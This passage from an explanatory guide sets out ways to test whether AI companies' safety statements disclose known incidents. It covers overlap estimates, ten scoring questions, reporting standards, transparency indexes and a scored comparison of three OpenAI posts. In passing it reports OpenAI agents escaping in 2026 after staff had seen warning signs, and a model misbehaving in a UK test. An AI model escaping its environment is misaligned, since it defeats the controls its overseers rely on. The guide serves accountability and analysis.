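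AI can also help with the search. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, looked for public information about six companies both by hand and with an AI agent. For each company, the agent found information that the manual search had missed on an average of 13 of 100 questions, but it overlooked information on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and telling the difference took expertise.

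The date a company learned of an incident is sometimes easy to find. Turki had reported Altman's apology three days before the April post. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, which covers OpenAI's post of 27 October 2025, reports that the Raines had sued in August.

### Estimate what the lists miss

A reader can roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists by checking how much the lists overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

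Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 20 appear in both. List A then includes two thirds of the incidents in list B. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A also includes about two thirds of all incidents, so the total is about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The two lists together include 50 different incidents, so about ten are missing from both.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which means that an incident's presence in one makes it neither more nor less likely to be in the other. It also depends on matching the entries correctly. The number shared does most of the work, so mistakes about it change the answer a great deal:

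| How the lists came about | Shared incidents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 60 |
| The editors of B copied many entries from A | 28 | About 43 |
| A mostly covers chatbots and B mostly covers agents | 5 | 240 |
| Independently, but different titles hide five of the matches | 15 | 80 |

It is harder to notice when both lists miss the same incidents. Suppose there were really 120 incidents, but newspapers covered only 60. If both lists come from newspapers, one can still have 40 incidents and the other 30, with 20 on both, and the estimate will still be 60. That would be the correct number of incidents that reached the news, but it would leave out the other 60.

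The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the press, so combining them gives little information about harm in private conversations. A better second list would come from a source other than the press, such as the notices a company sends to organisations its agents have affected.

The yearly totals have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. This 55% rise could come from more harm, more people using AI, more reporters writing about it, or all three.

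### Ten questions

With the list in hand, a reader can put these questions to the statement.

1. Does the company say why it is publishing now? Readers who know that a statement is a reply can look up the event. Anthropic opened its August 2026 post on safeguards with the incidents behind it, while readers of OpenAI's April post had to learn from Harrison Dupré that more lawsuits were coming.
2. Does it acknowledge the relevant known incidents? Cruise gave reporters a detailed account of its crash that ended just before the car dragged the woman.
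3. Does it say how many there were? In February 2026 OpenAI mentioned "a number of" lawsuits when it could have said 13.
4. Does it say out of how many? The total has to fit the product that the reader is asking about. In the UK test, the rate for all the models together hid how often Mythos 5 misbehaved.
5. Does it say when the company knew? The escape of OpenAI's agents looked like a surprise until August, when the company disclosed that staff had seen warning signs since May.
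6. Does it say which safeguard failed? At Tumbler Ridge two did: the threshold for calling the police and the check for banned users who return. A general apology would not tell readers which precautions they can still rely on.
7. Does it say which change answers that failure? Looser criteria for calling the police do nothing to find a banned user who has opened a new account.
8. Does it say what is missing, and why? The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack noted OpenAI's redactions in their report, so readers knew that something was missing.
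9. Has anyone independent checked it, and who decided what they could check? The same investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with the company.
10. Does the company promise to update it? Cruise kept its "complete stop" line for ten days after its leaders knew about the dragging. Anthropic corrected its July account in September and added a fourth incident.

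### What existing standards ask for

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for longer. Reports of drug trials used to give exact figures for the benefits but call the drug "generally well tolerated", a phrase that guidance from 2004 cited as an example of poor reporting. The current rules, CONSORT Harms 2022, change 13 items in the main checklist for reporting clinical trials and add three. Under these rules, researchers should state how many people suffered each harm, out of how many, and how they found the harms.

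The ten questions don't include that last requirement, but it can help readers judge a count. The rules separate harms that researchers looked for systematically from those that a patient happened to mention. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, whereas chatbot makers usually hear of users' deaths from outsiders. A count from a systematic search is much stronger evidence than a count of incidents a company has heard about. Trials also have a comparison group, which AI companies normally lack, so even a perfect count of deaths among users would not show how many a chatbot had caused.

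In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting single incidents. Its 29 criteria include what happened, who was harmed, how severely, and which AI system was involved. If the company had filled it in for Tumbler Ridge, it would have had ready most of the facts that its April post left out. But the framework is for describing an incident, and has no criterion for whether the company mentions the incident when it writes about its safeguards.

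Two indexes compare companies' openness more broadly. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Seven items concern what happens after a model's release, including two on whether the company discloses major security incidents and misuse. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas. One item covers how a company responded to major safety incidents, and another covers its commitments to report serious incidents and its record of doing so.

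| Company | Items met on monitoring after release, out of 7 (Wan and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for information sharing (Future of Life Institute) | What the Future of Life Institute found on telling governments about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | C+ | B+ | Procedures for the reports that California and the EU require |
| OpenAI | 5 | C | B- | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
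| Google | 3 | C | B- | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious risk that it has not reduced |
| Meta | 2 | D+ | D+ | Summaries of the risks of internal use, "as appropriate" |
| Alibaba | 0 | D- | D | Chinese rules require reports of unlawful content |
| xAI | 0 | F | D | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | D- | Chinese rules require reports of unlawful content |
| Mistral | 3 | F | D- | Nothing |

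OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on monitoring because of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The companies have identical marks on the two incident items.

OpenAI's B- for information sharing may also look odd beside the last column, especially as its answer came from its own survey response. The experts graded whole areas without fixed weights, so strengths on some items can offset a weakness on another. OpenAI had also published nine reports since February 2024 on people who misused its models. These are useful, but they cover misuse that OpenAI caught and stopped, and a company can publish many such reports while saying little about the cases it missed.

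Neither index tests whether a particular statement is complete, and both are already out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It relied mainly on public information and acknowledged that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful. The institute also campaigns on AI, and its information-sharing items include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which reveals little about how open the company is.

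The average score in the other index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made some of the old ones stricter. The scores also depend on effort, since companies gained almost ten points on average after they saw their first marks and replied.

These scores are most useful as background. They give a rough idea of how readily a company discloses information in general, which affects how much its silence about incidents should reassure readers.

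### Three OpenAI posts compared

The table applies the ten questions to OpenAI's posts of 26 August and 27 October 2025 on mental distress and its post of 28 April 2026 on violence. "Yes" earns one point and "partly" earns half a point.

| Question | August 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why now? | Yes. "Recent heartbreaking cases" led OpenAI to write early | Yes. It had just updated ChatGPT's main model | No |
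| Known incidents? | Partly. It mentioned "cases" but no death or lawsuit | No, though the Raines had sued two months earlier | No. It left out the shooting and the banned account |
| How many? | No | Partly. It estimated the share of users in distress, but not how many bad replies they received | No. It wrote of "a limited subset of cases" |
| Out of how many? | No | Partly. It gave the size of some test samples but not the number of weekly users | No |
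| When did it know? | No. It had "learned over time" | No | No |
| Which safeguard failed? | Yes. Safety training could weaken in long chats, and a classifier had underrated some content | Partly. It gave failure rates in tests but described no real failure | No. It listed the check for returning users without saying that one had got past it |
| Which change answers the failure? | Partly. It was adjusting the classifier, but did not say how it would fix long chats | Yes. It compared the new model with older ones, and reported over 95% reliability in long test conversations | No. It described improvements without connecting them to a failure |
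| What is missing, and why? | No | Partly. It explained the limits of its estimates but not what it had left out | No |
| Independent check? | No | Partly. Outside clinicians rated replies, but they belonged to OpenAI's own network and OpenAI ran the exercise | No. Experts advised on cases, but it cited no outside check |
| Promise to update? | No. It promised new features, not a further account | Partly. It expected its estimates to change but did not promise to publish new ones | Partly. It promised more about one safeguard "in the coming weeks" |
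| Points out of 10 | 3 | 5 | ½ |

The marks cover only what OpenAI wrote in each post, though it sometimes followed up. A week after the August post, it published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), with plans for the next 120 days. Sixteen days after the April post, it kept the promise it had made there by describing new safeguards for risks that emerge over time. Neither follow-up was a promise to report on incidents.

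The October post scores highest because OpenAI published measurements, including some unflattering ones. On difficult test conversations about mental health, the new model behaved as intended 92% of the time. The previous model, which many people had been using a few weeks earlier, did so only 27% of the time. But the October post gets a "no" for known incidents, while the August post gets a "partly". A parent would have learned more about risk from the October measurements, but the August post, though vaguer, was the better source on whether real cases existed.

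For this reason, a statement is incomplete if it leaves out a relevant incident that the company knew about and that appears in the outside record, even if it scores well on everything else. The other nine marks then show how incomplete it is, and where.

The April post's half point exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the post lost several marks for one omission. A company that doesn't acknowledge an incident can hardly say when it knew, which safeguard failed or what it changed in response. Without those three questions, the scores out of seven would be 1½ for August, 3½ for October and ½ for April. The order stays the same, but the gap between August and April narrows.

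It would have been particularly easy for OpenAI to say in April which change addressed which failure, because O'Leary had promised in her February letter to improve the system for detecting people who repeatedly break OpenAI's rules. The post mentions steps to stop banned users from returning, but leaves out OpenAI's promise to improve them and the reason for it.

Some marks are debatable. August's "yes" for timing could be a "partly", because OpenAI did not mention the lawsuit filed that day. Wan and colleagues had two people separately mark every item in their index, and the two agreed 89% of the time. At that rate, two readers would disagree on about three of the 30 marks above. They would probably disagree on more, because these questions require more judgement. Anyone who plans to publish a score should ask a second person to mark the statement without seeing the first marks.

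### Objections to the method

Whether the questions apply depends on what the company invites readers to rely on. Nobody expects the announcement of a new button to include a history of the company's failures. OpenAI's April post was not an incident report, but in it OpenAI invited readers to rely on procedures that it knew had already fallen short. If there is no relevant incident to acknowledge, most of the questions don't apply, but ideally the company would still say how it knows: "We searched our records from January to June and found no such case."

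A link to a full account may also be enough. Few people want every detail in a page for the general public, and in October OpenAI sensibly put more about its tests in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). But readers follow a link only if they have a reason to, so the company has to state beside it that something happened. The April post ends with an invitation to read more about OpenAI's "safety work and commitments", which would not lead anyone to expect an account of a mass shooting. One sentence would have been enough to give the main fact to readers who didn't click: "In 2025 we banned a user who later killed eight people, and this letter explains what we have changed since."

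Hindsight is a more serious problem, because an ordinary decision can look reckless once people know how it ended. The main protection against hindsight is the dates in the outside record. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to standard questions from the OECD, said that OpenAI ran certain tests in environments that "meet high security standards". OpenAI wrote this 15 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack's absence from the report is not an omission, even though the assurance will remind readers now of the agents that escaped in 2026. The attack could still be a reason to ask what evidence OpenAI had for the assurance at the time.

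Dates don't remove the bias completely, because people choose which statements to examine after something has gone wrong, as with all three posts in the table. A fairer study would pick statements at random, or assess each one on the day it appears, and compare companies that later had a scandal with companies that didn't. Without that comparison, the method can show that a particular statement was incomplete, but not that AI companies' statements usually are.

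A company can satisfy a checklist without saying anything specific. One question in the G7 report was whether the company uses incident reports, including other organisations', to identify risks. OpenAI's entire answer was "yes". That may well be true, but readers can't tell which reports OpenAI used or what it changed as a result. Similarly, a company could claim to have acknowledged its incidents by writing that it "learns from past events".

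Earlier editions of Wan and colleagues' index gave companies a point for describing what a model could do, even if the description was as empty as "text generation". The 2025 edition gives the point only for naming the specific abilities that the company trained the model to have. Safety statements can be judged in the same way. An answer should count only if it contains something that an outsider could show to be wrong, such as a date, a number or the name of a safeguard. Even a company that wrote only to pass would then have to publish facts that a court, a regulator or a reporter could check.
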